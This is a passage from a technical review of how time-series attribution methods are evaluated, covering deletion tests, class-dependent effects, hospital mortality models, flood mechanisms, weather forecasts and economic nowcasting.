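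Many deletion tests remove all the top-ranked cells at once, which Jang and colleagues show can penalise a correct ranking. Suppose one reading raises a patient's risk by 30 percentage points and another lowers it by 30. A method that ranks these two highest scores zero, because removing both leaves the risk unchanged. A method that picks two minor readings, each adding 2 points, scores higher because removing them changes the risk by 4 points.

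Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes cells one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes:

CPD = Σ |F(record with k cells removed) − F(record with k + 1 cells removed)|

In the example, the correct ranking now scores 60 points and the poor one scores 4. The published version also sums over the classes, which doubles both scores when there are two classes.

The rankings changed a great deal on hospital mortality data. The table includes ContraLSP, the method that trains its replacements to resemble records of a different kind. A lower number is better in the first column of results and a higher number in the second:

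| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 20% of cells at once | CPD for the top 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| WinIT | 98.9% | 0.020 |

ContraLSP went from first to last among the 14 methods that Jang and colleagues tested. The best evidence that cancellation was responsible comes from ranking the same integrated gradients attributions in two ways. When the researchers ranked cells by absolute score and removed the top 10%, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked by signed score, so that the removed cells all pushed in one direction, the figure fell to 85.5%, better than ExtremalMask's 93.0%.

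CPD also has weaknesses. It adds up every change in the output, including jumps that occur because a half-deleted record looks strange. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could raise its score by alternating positive and negative cells. On Switch-Feature, the two methods that were best at finding the planted cells had lower CPD than most of the simpler ones. ExtremalMask and ContraLSP had areas under the recall curve of 0.75 and 0.85, and CPDs of 0.174 and 0.158. TIMING had an area of 0.43 and the highest CPD, 0.208.

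Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same methods on the same hospital database. Leung and colleagues deleted each patient's top 50 readings and measured how much worse the model became at separating patients who died from those who survived. Its score fell by 0.099 with WinIT's ranking and by 0.020 with the integrated gradients ranking. Jang and colleagues used CPD, which adds up the changes differently, and integrated gradients scored 0.342 to WinIT's 0.020. They also replaced deleted readings with zeros, whereas Leung and colleagues carried earlier readings forward.

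### The replacement can decide the winner

Zhao and colleagues measured how much depends on the replacement alone. They ranked cells by TempShap's signed values, which put the cells that most reduce the error first, and deleted them in steps of 10%. The runs covered three datasets, three types of model and three training runs of each, 27 in all. They did everything twice, once replacing cells with training averages and once with matched values, which a statistical model predicted from the remaining cells. The table shows how many of the 27 runs TempShap won:

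| TempShap compared with | Average as replacement | Matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
| PAX-TS | 24 | 3 |
| Removing one cell at a time | 26 | 11 |

When averages replace the deleted readings, the signed ranking benefits from deleting harmful readings last. Midway through the test, mostly misleading readings remain, and the forecast can become worse than it would be with no readings. This happened most clearly with the linear model on weather data. Matched replacements probably prevent it by partly restoring the deleted readings from their neighbours, but Zhao and colleagues leave the explanation open. Ranking by absolute Shapley value did best with matched replacements, although it roughly tied with PAX-TS with averages.

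On the oil temperature data, the statistical model's predictions were worse than plain averages in 22 of 72 checks. Even without those runs, the signed ranking beat single-cell removal in only 5 of 18 cases.

Methods tend to do best when the test removes data the same way they do. TempShap computes its scores using training averages, and it won when the test used them too. TIMING moves cells towards zero. With 10% of cells removed from the hospital data, its CPD was 0.597 against 0.549 for integrated gradients when the test replaced them with zeros, but only 0.250 against 0.243 when it used averages. Menadjiev and colleagues report that GRAIL beat twelve other methods on all six of their datasets, in a test that removed parts of the signal with the same kind of generator GRAIL uses. Such results show that a method is good at estimating the effect of its own kind of removal, but they don't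 settle which kind a hospital should care about.

The test by Zhao and colleagues also cannot show whether the importance maps for single windows were right. They computed one ranking of cells, each a variable at a given lag, from 24 windows and applied it to 24 others, so they tested a static importance map.

### Deletion tests that work for only one class

Averages can mislead in the tests too. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, calculated degradation scores separately for each class, using four datasets, two types of network and five attribution methods. They also proposed an adjusted score, which for two classes is

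adjusted DS = average DS − ½ × |DS of class 1 − DS of class 0|

When both classes have the same number of records, as here, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. On FordA, a two-class dataset, one combination of network and method averaged 0.205 with zeros as the replacement, among the best results for that dataset, but its adjusted score was −0.001. The two classes must therefore have scored about 0.41 and 0, so the test worked well for one class and not at all for the other. Baer and colleagues found that the replacements with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

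They suggest that networks associate certain replacement values with a class. In the hospital model, zero looks like a healthy reading, so deleting a dying patient's alarming readings would lower the risk score. Deleting a healthy patient's readings would only swap normal values for other normal values, so the score would change little however good the map was. Because most patients survive, an average over all patients would mostly reflect the healthy ones, for whom the test does not work.

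The gap could also arise because attributions really are better for one class. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested this with planted signals. Each record had 150 time steps and one pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position. The classes differed only in the height or length of the pattern. Attributions matched the planted pattern's location better for the class with the larger pattern in seven of eight datasets, but deletion tests rated them better for the other class in six of eight.

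The two measures also disagreed about individual records. Within each dataset and class, their rank correlation was between −0.18 and 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Deletion scores were therefore of very little use for identifying which maps marked the planted pattern.

### Nearly flat profiles on real data

The planted signals in these tests were mostly confined to a few cells, and a time-indexed map has an obvious advantage there. Real forecasters may not behave like that: most of the lag profiles that Zhao and colleagues computed on real data were nearly uniform. With 24 lags numbered from 0 to 23, a perfectly flat profile has its centre at 11.5. These are the centres they measured:

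| Data | LSTM | Transformer | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Oil temperature | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange rates | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

If a model used only the latest reading, the centre would be 23. No type of model consistently favoured recent readings more than the other types did. Sampling noise does not explain the flat shapes, because repeated estimates of the most important variable's profile were almost identical for eight of the nine models, all except the exchange-rate transformer.

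This suggests that a lag axis does not always add information. Where a profile is flat, one score per variable describes the average use of the window about as well as 24 scores do. Whether a flat average could hide windows in which different lags matter depends partly on the type of model. A linear model has the same weights in every window, so a flat profile means that it spreads its reliance over the whole window. An LSTM or a transformer can rely on different lags at different times, which only maps for separate windows would show.

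The shape of a profile also depends on the method. In preliminary results on weather data, *NVExplain* compares two maps of importance by lag and forecast horizon. TimeSHAP's map scattered importance over unrelated lags, while the paper's own method gave a concentrated pattern that faded smoothly. The paper rightly treats the smooth map as easier to read, but without a planted signal, its appearance can't show whether the model behaves that way.

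### From planted signals to models in use

A planted signal shows where the information is in the data, but a network may use only part of it. Ismail and colleagues note that their networks could classify a record without using every signal cell. In the tests by Baer and colleagues, some patterns were a raised level lasting 30 or 60 steps, and the attribution methods seem to have marked the points where the level changed. If the network needs only those points, the map is correct, but a score based on the planted cells counts the rest of the pattern as missed. A low score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the network uses only part of the signal.

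A high score shows only that a method can find a signal of a certain size and shape in a certain kind of noise. A hospital's model may combine dozens of weak, overlapping effects in correlated readings, with values missing whenever nobody ordered a test. None of the planted datasets described here reproduces all of that, so a method that finds a lone spike may still fail on hospital data.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes a check for real models. If an explanation marks a reading as irrelevant, changing only that reading in the window should leave the forecast the same. An analyst can run this check on any model, but it contradicts the paper's answer for f₃, the earlier example in which x₁ should score zero even though changing x₁ alone changes the output. They disagree because the check tests the model on inputs outside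 the data support, while the paper defines the correct answer using only inputs within it.

Planting a fault in real data avoids some of these problems. Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms, so they knew the correct answer even though the model and all the other readings were real. A hospital could do the same with its own model. For example, it could add 10 beats per minute to one monitor's readings from a chosen day, then check whether the model's explanations show the change and how many days that takes.

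## Hospital models: how the drivers of risk change during a stay

Researchers have often explained hospital models with a single ranking of the inputs. In *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021) trained recurrent networks on three American intensive care databases to predict whether a patient would die in the unit. The input was 7 vital signs and 16 laboratory tests from the 48 hours before death or discharge. They ranked the variables by averaging SHAP values over all patients and hours.

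Platelet count, urea nitrogen and glucose ranked highest among the laboratory tests in all three databases, while creatinine ranked near the bottom. Urea nitrogen and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail, so urea nitrogen's score may include some of creatinine's importance. Yet a large rise in creatinine stood out in the explanation for one patient who died. A hospital that stopped measuring creatinine because of its low rank could have missed that warning.

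The ranking also differed between databases. Breathing rate was the most important vital sign in one and second to last in the other two, which come from a single hospital. Bedside monitors recorded breathing automatically in the first database, up to 20 times an hour, while nurses checked the readings hourly in the other two. The difference may therefore come from how the data were collected as well as from the patients.

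Na Pattalung and colleagues also averaged the scores hour by hour, and the scores were largest in the last hours before death. Because every window ended at death or discharge, this average avoids the blurring caused by averaging by clock hour. But ward staff don't know how many hours a patient has left, so they could not use such a map to decide which readings to watch now.

### Scores that shift during the stay

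More recent studies recalculate the scores at several points in a stay. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 9,496 injured patients in Denmark, 3.9% of whom died within 30 days. A single transformer updates the predicted risk of death as new data arrive, from the ambulance onwards. The researchers cut off the records at successive times and computed SHAP values for each cutoff.

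Age's mean absolute SHAP value rose from 0.171 one hour after first contact to 0.465 after 14 days, with almost all of the rise in the first week. At seven days, a score for existing illnesses had overtaken age, at 0.530 against 0.455, but its importance later declined. Among the repeated measurements, a coma score mattered most in the first hour, and lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, was important between 6 and 24 hours. By day 14, the injury severity score was the most important continuous measurement. That score enters the record only when staff register a diagnosis or write a note, so its late rise in importance may partly reflect when they make those entries.

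Drugs were also important inputs, and the importance of heart and circulation drugs peaked at three days. Millarch and colleagues point out that doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so the drugs' importance to the model may reflect the doctors' judgement. The peak does not mean that the drugs are most harmful or helpful at three days.

The scores for repeated measurements also need care because Millarch and colleagues averaged them over recorded readings, while age has one score per patient. If ten heart-rate readings have a total importance of 1, their average score is 0.1, but if a hundred readings have the same total, the average is 0.01. The score per reading can therefore fall even if the model relies on heart rate as a whole just as much as before.

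In *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) used data on 26,218 heart attack patients to train separate models for 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours before the outcome. Closer to death, being on a ventilator ranked lower as a predictor relative to high lactate, low albumin (a blood protein) and low systolic blood pressure. They suggest that staff should watch different measurements depending on how far ahead they want to predict.

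The German study *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* (Britsch, Britsch and colleagues, 2025) updated the risk of death daily for 9,786 intensive care patients. Among those who died, the average importance of alertness, lactate, blood pressure and a drug that raises blood pressure grew as death approached. The importance of age also grew. A patient's age hardly changes during a stay, so this increase must have another source, such as an interaction between age and the other measurements. The group of patients being averaged also changes with the time before death, because someone who died on the third day has no scores for a week before death.

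### Attributions along a survival curve

A survival model predicts a whole curve, S(t), the probability that the patient is still alive at each future time t. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, calculate a separate Shapley value for every point on the curve:

φ(t, d) = average over all orders of [ expected S(t) after revealing variable d − expected S(t) just before ]

An invented patient with low blood pressure and advanced age shows how the order of variables can change:

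| Known about the patient | Chance of surviving 1 day | Chance of surviving 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 85% |
| Low blood pressure | 90% | 79% |
| Advanced age | 97% | 70% |
| Both | 88% | 62% |

Blood pressure contributes −8.5 percentage points to the predicted chance of surviving one day, and age contributes −1.5. For 30-day survival, blood pressure contributes −7 and age −16, so the main reason for concern changes from blood pressure to age.

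Everyone is alive at time zero, so all attributions start at zero and tend to grow as the predicted curves separate. Krzyziński and colleagues therefore also divide each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions of all variables at that time. In the example, blood pressure's share falls from 85% to 30%, although its attribution in percentage points barely changes. They can also add up a variable's absolute values over the whole curve into a single score, which again hides how the ranking of variables changes over time.

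They tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients. One variable first lowers and later raises the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given moment among those still alive. A random survival forest, a collection of decision trees for survival data, learned this reversal, and the variable's attribution changed sign for 95% of the patients. With a Cox model, the standard method in medicine, it changed sign for none of them. A Cox model assumes that a variable multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times, so it cannot learn the reversal, and an explanation of the model cannot show it. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, found the same contrast for a simulated treatment that helps at first and does harm later.

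However, a change of sign is weak evidence by itself. In the forest, a variable that was almost pure noise also changed sign for 48% of patients, because values near zero switch sign easily.

A reversal in a variable's effect also appears late in the survival curve. According to the formula behind the simulation by Krzyziński and colleagues, the variable starts to raise the hazard at about t = 2.1. But patients with the variable died less often before then, and survival at any time depends on the hazard up to that point. Integrating the formula shows that the variable lowers the chance of survival only from about t = 5.2. A doctor therefore needs the hazard to see when a treatment becomes harmful, and the survival curve to estimate a patient's chance of living to a certain date.

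For one patient in a set of 299 with heart failure, the forest's explanation showed that the heart's pumping capacity mattered more at later times. This change is along the forecast horizon of a single prediction, made at one moment. To show how the drivers of risk change during a stay, a hospital would have to recompute the curves whenever new readings arrive.

### Four causes of a changing score

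If the average importance score for age rises during a stay, the model may be relying more on age. But the score can also rise because different patients remain in hospital, because predictions have moved further from the average, or because the researchers trained a different model for each time point.

When patients leave, a feature's mean absolute attribution can change even if the model stays fixed. The average age in the Danish data was 42. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a patient's score for every year above 42 and subtracts 0.01 for every year below. At first, patients' ages differ from 42 by 18 years on average, so age has a mean absolute attribution of 0.18. If only 70-year-olds remain after two weeks, the attribution rises to 0.28, even though age can no longer distinguish the remaining patients from each other.

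Millarch and colleagues computed their SHAP averages only on patients still in hospital at each time, using at most 500 of them. They warn that this group is increasingly made up of patients with long stays. They kept all patients at every time for one of their accuracy tests, but not for the SHAP averages. Recalculating the one-hour scores only for patients who stayed at least 14 days would show how much of the rise in age's importance comes from the change in patients.

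Another likely cause of the rise is that the predictions spread out. SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so they tend to grow together when the model becomes more certain. Between one hour and seven days, the score for age grew 2.7-fold and the score for the ambulance crew's assessment of consciousness grew 3.3-fold. The consciousness score was 80% of the age score at one hour and 98% at seven days, so most of the growth was common to both. A uniform increase would not change the order of the scores. The change in order between age and existing illnesses is therefore better evidence that the model's reliance shifted, although a change in the patients could also have caused it.

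Yamamoto, Sakuragi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting mortality dynamics in cancer patients*, trained 90 models on blood and urine tests from 8,976 Japanese cancer patients who had died, one for each of the last 90 days of life. Each model learned to tell that day's test results apart from results 168 days before death. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.625 at 90 days to 0.965 on the last day. To make SHAP values comparable between models, the researchers divided each model's values by its largest. This also magnifies the noise in the models for the earliest days, which were only slightly better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that comparing SHAP values between models of different accuracy is difficult.

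Their clearest result is a change in ranking, which does not depend on the rescaling because dividing all of a model's scores by the same number cannot change their order. Urea nitrogen ranked low until about 30 days before death, then quickly rose to third place behind albumin and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Random differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation, since they would probably make the ranking jump from day to day instead of following a trend.

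The average still hid differences between patients, because it mostly described the largest group. When Yamamoto and colleagues clustered 546 patients by their SHAP values on the day before death, they found three groups. In the largest, with 367 patients, low albumin and inflammation both contributed strongly. In a group of 114, the most important test over the last 90 days was one for tissue damage. In the remaining 65, albumin dominated and inflammation contributed little.

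With only a few models, the effect of retraining is harder to rule out. For a heart attack patient who stayed four days, Mesinovic and colleagues' 24-hour model summarises 72 hours of readings and their 6-hour model summarises those same hours plus 18 more, so 80% of the hours in the 6-hour model's summary are also in the 24-hour model's. The change in ranking could come from the 18 new hours, from retraining, or from a different group of patients, because each model requires a different minimum stay. The researchers checked that adding random noise variables left the top of the ranking unchanged, but training each model several times would have tested the ranking more directly.

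*Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* (Li and Jiang, 2026) combines several of these problems. Li and Jiang predicted whether 12,041 diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30, 60 or 365 days. The importance of the length of the first stay rose from 0.0106 for the 30-day window to 0.0172 for 60 days and 0.0453 for 365 days. But the first two scores come from a neural network and the third from a random forest. The forest, unlike the network, was trained with extra weight on readmitted patients. When only 6% of patients return, this weighting raises the predicted probabilities and spreads them out. For the 365-day window, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.201 for the forest and 0.052 for a neural network. Much of the increase from 0.0172 to 0.0453 could therefore come from the change of model.

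Li and Jiang could have avoided this by using a neural network for all three windows, since at 365 days it ranked patients almost as well as the forest. They also selected the inputs separately for each window. Diabetic eye disease was an input only to the 365-day model, so it could not receive a score in the other two windows. Length of stay, age, an inflammation index and occupation all scored higher than eye disease, the top complication, although Li and Jiang conclude that chronic complications dominate the long-term risk.

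The table shows which of the rival causes each study's design excludes:

| Study | Time axis | Same model throughout | Same patients throughout | Allows for spread of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millarch and colleagues | time since first contact | yes | no | no |
| Mesinovic and colleagues | hours before outcome | no | no | yes, compares ranks |
| Britsch and colleagues, average | days before death | no | no | no |
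| Yamamoto and colleagues | days before death | no | no | yes, rescales |
| Li and Jiang | forecast horizon | no | yes | no |
| Krzyziński and colleagues, one patient | forecast horizon | yes | yes | yes, in the rescaled version |

None of the averages over patients rules out all three. A study could rule them out by applying one model to a fixed group of patients, using the same background records at every time, and reporting each variable's share of the total importance. Even then, a variable's share could grow because its readings had become more extreme, with no change in how the model responds to them.

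Britsch and colleagues avoid most of these problems by comparing the same patient across days. For one patient who died, they subtracted each day's SHAP values from the next day's. The average prediction cancels out, so the differences add up to the change in the model's output. No other patients enter or leave the comparison. The model also stays the same, except between the first and second days, because the first day has its own model.

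In this patient, ventilator pressure and oxygen saturation drove the first rise in risk, and blood pressure and lactate drove the next. This order could be a useful warning sign, but one selected patient is not enough to establish that breathing usually fails first. Almost a third of the patients in the study moved between risk categories during their stay, so the researchers could repeat the subtraction for each of those patients and count how often each order occurs.

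### Different maps five minutes apart

Maps are useful for following one patient closely only if they are stable from one prediction to the next. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* applied 14 explanation methods to a transformer that predicts circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. Each record covers a week in 2,016 five-minute steps with 231 variables per step, or 465,696 cells. A method that explains every prediction separately therefore produces 2,016 maps for a single patient, containing about 939 million scores in total.

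Maps from other gradient and SHAP methods, and from methods that remove inputs, also differed sharply between two neighbouring steps in each of two patients, like the GradientSHAP maps described earlier. The researchers argue that a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes. They therefore conclude that these methods fail, and they recommend learned masks such as Dynamask and ExtremalMask.

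The model itself could also be unstable. GradientSHAP uses random sampling, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which also compare the input with a baseline, do not. Their maps still changed between neighbouring steps, which suggests that the model's response to its inputs changed. With 231 overlapping variables, a model can reach the same risk in different ways. Suppose the predicted risk is 50 points above average at both steps. If lactate contributes 40 points and blood pressure 10 at the first step, and the reverse at the second, both maps may be correct. Smoothing them would hide a fault in the model that the hospital should know about.

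The choice of moments may have made this more likely. The prediction task covers only patients who are not yet in circulatory failure, but the four maps come from times when the patients were already in failure. The model may have had little or no training on such moments, so it could behave erratically then even if it is stable before a failure, when staff would use it.

Part of the difference could also come from how the maps are aligned. Gradient and SHAP methods gave the highest scores to the current step and almost no importance to earlier steps. When maps are aligned by clock time, one that marks only the readings at step 199 shares no marked cells with one that marks only those at step 200, even if both rank the variables identically. Aligning the maps by lag would remove this difference.

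Some maps do point to an error in the method or the model. Several methods that remove or shuffle inputs gave scores to readings taken after the prediction. The researchers had designed the transformer to use only current and past readings, so changing a later one should not affect the prediction. Either the software assigned the scores to the wrong steps or the model had access to some later readings. Changing only the later readings and checking whether the prediction changes would show which.

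A similar check can help show whether the explanation method or the model is unstable. An analyst can take the variable whose score changed most between two steps, replace its readings in both records and rerun the model. If the effect on the prediction differs as much as the scores do, the model's behaviour has changed. If the effect is the same at both steps, the change in score more likely comes from the explanation method. Retraining the model from different starting points would show whether the instability is specific to one training run.

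*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* does not settle how to combine the maps, one per prediction, into something a person can read, even if the maps are stable. It mentions plain averaging and a rolling window as possibilities. Averaging by clock time shows which readings had a lasting influence, while averaging by lag shows how far back the influential readings usually are. A one-hour rolling average would combine 12 maps, and a longer window would reduce noise but blur changes over time. For a doctor responding to an alarm, the most useful summary may be the difference between the map at the alarm and one from before the risk began to rise, as in the German study.

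## Rivers, weather and the economy: drivers that change with the season or the crisis

Records of rivers, weather and national economies cover decades, whereas a hospital stay lasts days or weeks. Researchers in these fields explain single floods or forecasts partly to learn whether the causes of such events are changing, though a change in the explanations may come from the model rather than the world.

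### The highest flow of the year

Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, explained the highest flow of each year in 977 European catchments, the areas that drain into a river. This gave them 53,968 floods between 1950 and 2020. For each catchment they trained ten LSTMs, each on a different nine-tenths of the record, to calculate a day's flow from 180 days of rain, temperature and day length. They kept only catchments where the networks' average score on the held-out data was above 0.5 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the usual measure in hydrology:

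NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean flow)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the mean flow scores 0. The median catchment scored 0.74.

Integrated gradients produced a map of 3 × 180 = 540 cells for each flood. The researchers averaged the maps from the ten networks, then added up each variable's attributions over the last seven days and over the 173 days before that. They divided the six resulting numbers by their total size, so that large and small floods counted equally, and clustered them. Three groups fitted best:

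| Largest contribution | Likely mechanism | Share of floods | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the last 7 days | heavy rain | 49.9% | west-facing coasts and mountain ranges |
| Earlier rain | wet soil | 34.6% | north European plain, southern Scandinavia |
| Temperature in the last 7 days | melting snow | 15.5% | northern Europe, the Alps |

An average over all floods would mostly reflect rain, the main driver in 84.5% of them. It would also obscure the role of temperature. Recent warmth raises the flow in snowmelt floods, while earlier warmth generally lowers it in the other two groups of floods, probably by drying the soil.

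Averaging by catchment would also lose information, because 52.1% of the catchments had no single dominant mechanism. However, the rule for dominance was strict, since one mechanism had to lead the next by more than 70 percentage points. A catchment with 80% heavy-rain floods and 20% wet-soil floods counted as mixed.

### Seventy years of floods

Jiang and colleagues looked for trends in the 818 catchments with at least 15 years of data both before and after 1985. The share of snowmelt floods fell by 0.8 percentage points per decade, or about 6 points over seven decades. The share of heavy-rain floods rose by 1.1 points per decade, or about 8 points over the same period, though with weaker statistical support. Yet 79.6% of the catchments kept the same dominant mechanism or mixture, and none switched from one single mechanism to another, so labelling each catchment by its dominant mechanism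 or mixture would have missed most of the change.

The European trend is an average across regions that differ. In southeast England, heavy-rain floods became less common. Rainfall in the wettest week of the year hardly changed there, but more rain fell in the month before the flood week, so the soil was probably wetter.

Trends for single rivers are much less certain, because each river contributes only one flood a year. Jiang and colleagues calculated the shares over moving 20-year windows. If 15.5% of a river's floods come from snowmelt, a window contains about three snowmelt floods, and the standard error of the share is about 8 percentage points. With 818 catchments tested at the 5% level, about 41 would show a significant trend in any one mechanism by chance. The European trend is based on far more floods, though these are not all independent, because one storm can flood many rivers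 at once.

The sharp boundaries between groups add some uncertainty, because small changes in many floods near a boundary could shift the shares noticeably. For example, a flood with 45% of its total attribution on recent rain and 40% on earlier rain will probably count as a heavy-rain flood, and one with the percentages reversed as a wet-soil flood. Moving the cutoff between recent and earlier rain from seven days to five changed the overall shares by about one percentage point, and the trends stayed similar.

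### A year of attributions for each flood day

In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) studied 5,203 catchments around the world with a single LSTM. Its inputs are 14 weather, snow and soil variables over 365 days (5,110 cells) and 51 fixed properties of the catchment, such as its slope. They computed SHAP values for the 10% of days with the highest flow in each catchment between 2001 and 2014.

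They divided the year into seven windows, from the last three days to the period more than 180 days back. For each variable and window, they recorded the signed sum of the attributions, the sum of their sizes, their average timing and their concentration:

concentration = (Σ p² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of days in the window and p is each day's share of the total size. Over three days, rain attributions of 6, 0 and 0 give a concentration of 1, while attributions of 2, 2 and 2 give 0. Both sum to 6, so a method that keeps only sums cannot distinguish one day of heavy rain from three days of steady rain.

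Clustering produced six groups. Older conditions mattered most in three of them, as with delayed snowmelt. The other three depended on recent weather, including flash floods after intense rain. Slope was among the main inputs in four of the six groups, so some groups may distinguish types of catchment more than types of event.

To test whether the groups carried enough information, Levinkopf and colleagues trained a simpler model to reproduce the LSTM's output from the probabilities of the six groups, with weights that depended on the catchment. It reached an NSE above 0.7 in 50.3% of catchments, but in only 10.9% when they formed the groups from plain sums over three broad windows. The comparison changed both the number of windows and the statistics, so it does not show which mattered more. Plain sums over two windows were enough for Jiang and colleagues, but they only needed to separate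 three broad mechanisms, not to reproduce the size of the flow.

These scores measure agreement with the LSTM, whose median NSE against measured flow was about 0.60. Levinkopf and colleagues warn that an explanation could sound plausible even where the LSTM is systematically wrong, and they recommend showing the model's past errors next to the explanations. The highest 10% of days is about 37 days a year, so many of them must belong to the same flood, and in dry catchments some may not be flood days at all.

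### Weather weeks ahead

Weather forecasts several weeks ahead are usually little better than guessing. But some states of the ocean and tropical atmosphere make later weather more predictable, and meteorologists call forecasts made at these times "forecasts of opportunity". Averaging importance maps over every forecast would mix these with the many made when the model had little useful information.

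In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) used a small network to predict whether the temperature near Seattle would be above or below normal three months later. Its input was a 4,050-cell global map of one month's sea surface temperatures. They trained it on data from 1950 to 2005 and tested it on 168 forecasts from 2006 to 2019. The network was right in 62% of the test forecasts, and in 82% of the tenth to which it gave the highest probability. That tenth is only about 17 forecasts, about 14 of them right. Even if those forecasts were independent, the 95% interval for the 82% figure would run from 57% to 96%.

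They explained the forecasts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. In its basic form, the rule is

R(i) = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ] × R(j)

where R is a unit's relevance, xᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received inputs of 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2.

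The average map for 63 confident and correct forecasts highlighted the tropical eastern Pacific, the region of El Niño, a periodic ocean warming already known to affect North American weather. But for one of these forecasts, the most relevant area was a small region of the Pacific outside the tropics. The average showed the most common source of predictability but hid this rarer one. It also left out the confident forecasts that were wrong. There were about 21 of these if the network was equally selective in both periods. If their maps also highlighted the tropical eastern Pacific, El Niño would explain the network's confidence better than its accuracy.

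*Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network* (Mayer and Barnes, 2021) applied the same method to the North Atlantic. The network used maps of infrared radiation leaving the tropics, which is low over tall storm clouds, to predict the sign of a circulation anomaly 22 days later. Accuracy rose with the network's confidence. The relevance maps highlighted cloud patterns typical of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pair of stormy and dry regions that moves from the Indian Ocean to the central Pacific over 20 to 90 days.

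Meteorologists divide this cycle into eight phases. One map resembled phases 3–4 and another phases 7–8, when the stormy and dry regions have roughly changed places, so averaging the two cloud patterns would largely cancel them out. Both maps fit earlier evidence, cited in *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025), that the oscillation affects North Atlantic weather patterns up to about 20 days later. *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network* also reports a possible new tropical pattern, which does not yet have such support.

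An average can still be the right summary of a shared pattern. *Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (2019) used a network to identify the current phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation and compared the network's maps with the oscillation's known structure. The average maps matched the main features in both winter and summer, but maps for four separate days in phase 7 differed from one another.

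### Predictability that changes by decade

In *Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using explainable AI*, Arcodia, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a large set of climate simulations to predict rain or snow several weeks ahead from tropical conditions. In the confident forecasts, predictability rose and fell from decade to decade. The relationships the networks had learned also held in recent data based on real observations.

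Simulations help with the shortage of events because researchers can run the same century many times, while the observed record contains only a few decades of each kind. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) found that a network predicted a major North Atlantic pressure pattern better when El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña, was moderate or strong. Its predictions were less accurate in recent decades. The paper suggests a slow cycle in Atlantic temperatures as a possible cause but does not settle the question. A decade has only ten early winters, so a few unusual ones could also lower the score.

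### Singapore before, during and after COVID

Official economic growth figures arrive after the quarter has ended, so economists estimate current growth from other data, a practice called nowcasting. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) compared nine machine-learning models for nowcasting Singapore's growth, using about 70 variables from 1990 onwards. The models nowcast 26 quarters: 12 before COVID, the four quarters of 2020, and ten from 2021 to mid-2023.

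The table shows average importance scores for three of the models. The lasso is a linear model that sets many weights to zero, and its scores are its weights. The random forest's scores measure how much each variable helps to split the training data. The GRU is a recurrent network, and its scores come from integrated gradients. Scores can be compared only within the same model.

| Model | Variable | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021–2023 | All quarters |
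|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | employee pay | 3.100 | 1.559 | not in top ten | 1.684 |
| Lasso | unit labour cost | −3.075 | −1.549 | not in top ten | −1.657 |
| Lasso | industrial production | 0.763 | 0.952 | 1.167 | 0.947 |
| Random forest | industrial production | 0.262 | 0.154 | 0.208 | 0.224 |
| Random forest | air cargo | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.405 | 0.217 |
| GRU | industrial production | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.722 | 0.670 |
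| GRU | operating surplus | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0.367 | 0.409 |

Employee pay ranks first in the lasso over all quarters. But its weight after 2020, calculated from the averages, was only about 0.03, so the ranking reflects a model that Attolico's procedure had already replaced. The 2020 average of 1.559 may also hide a sudden change. It is consistent with two quarters at about 3.1 and two near zero, and the 95% interval for 2020 is 3.0 wide. In the random forest, industrial production and air cargo are almost tied overall, although they were far apart before and after the crisis.

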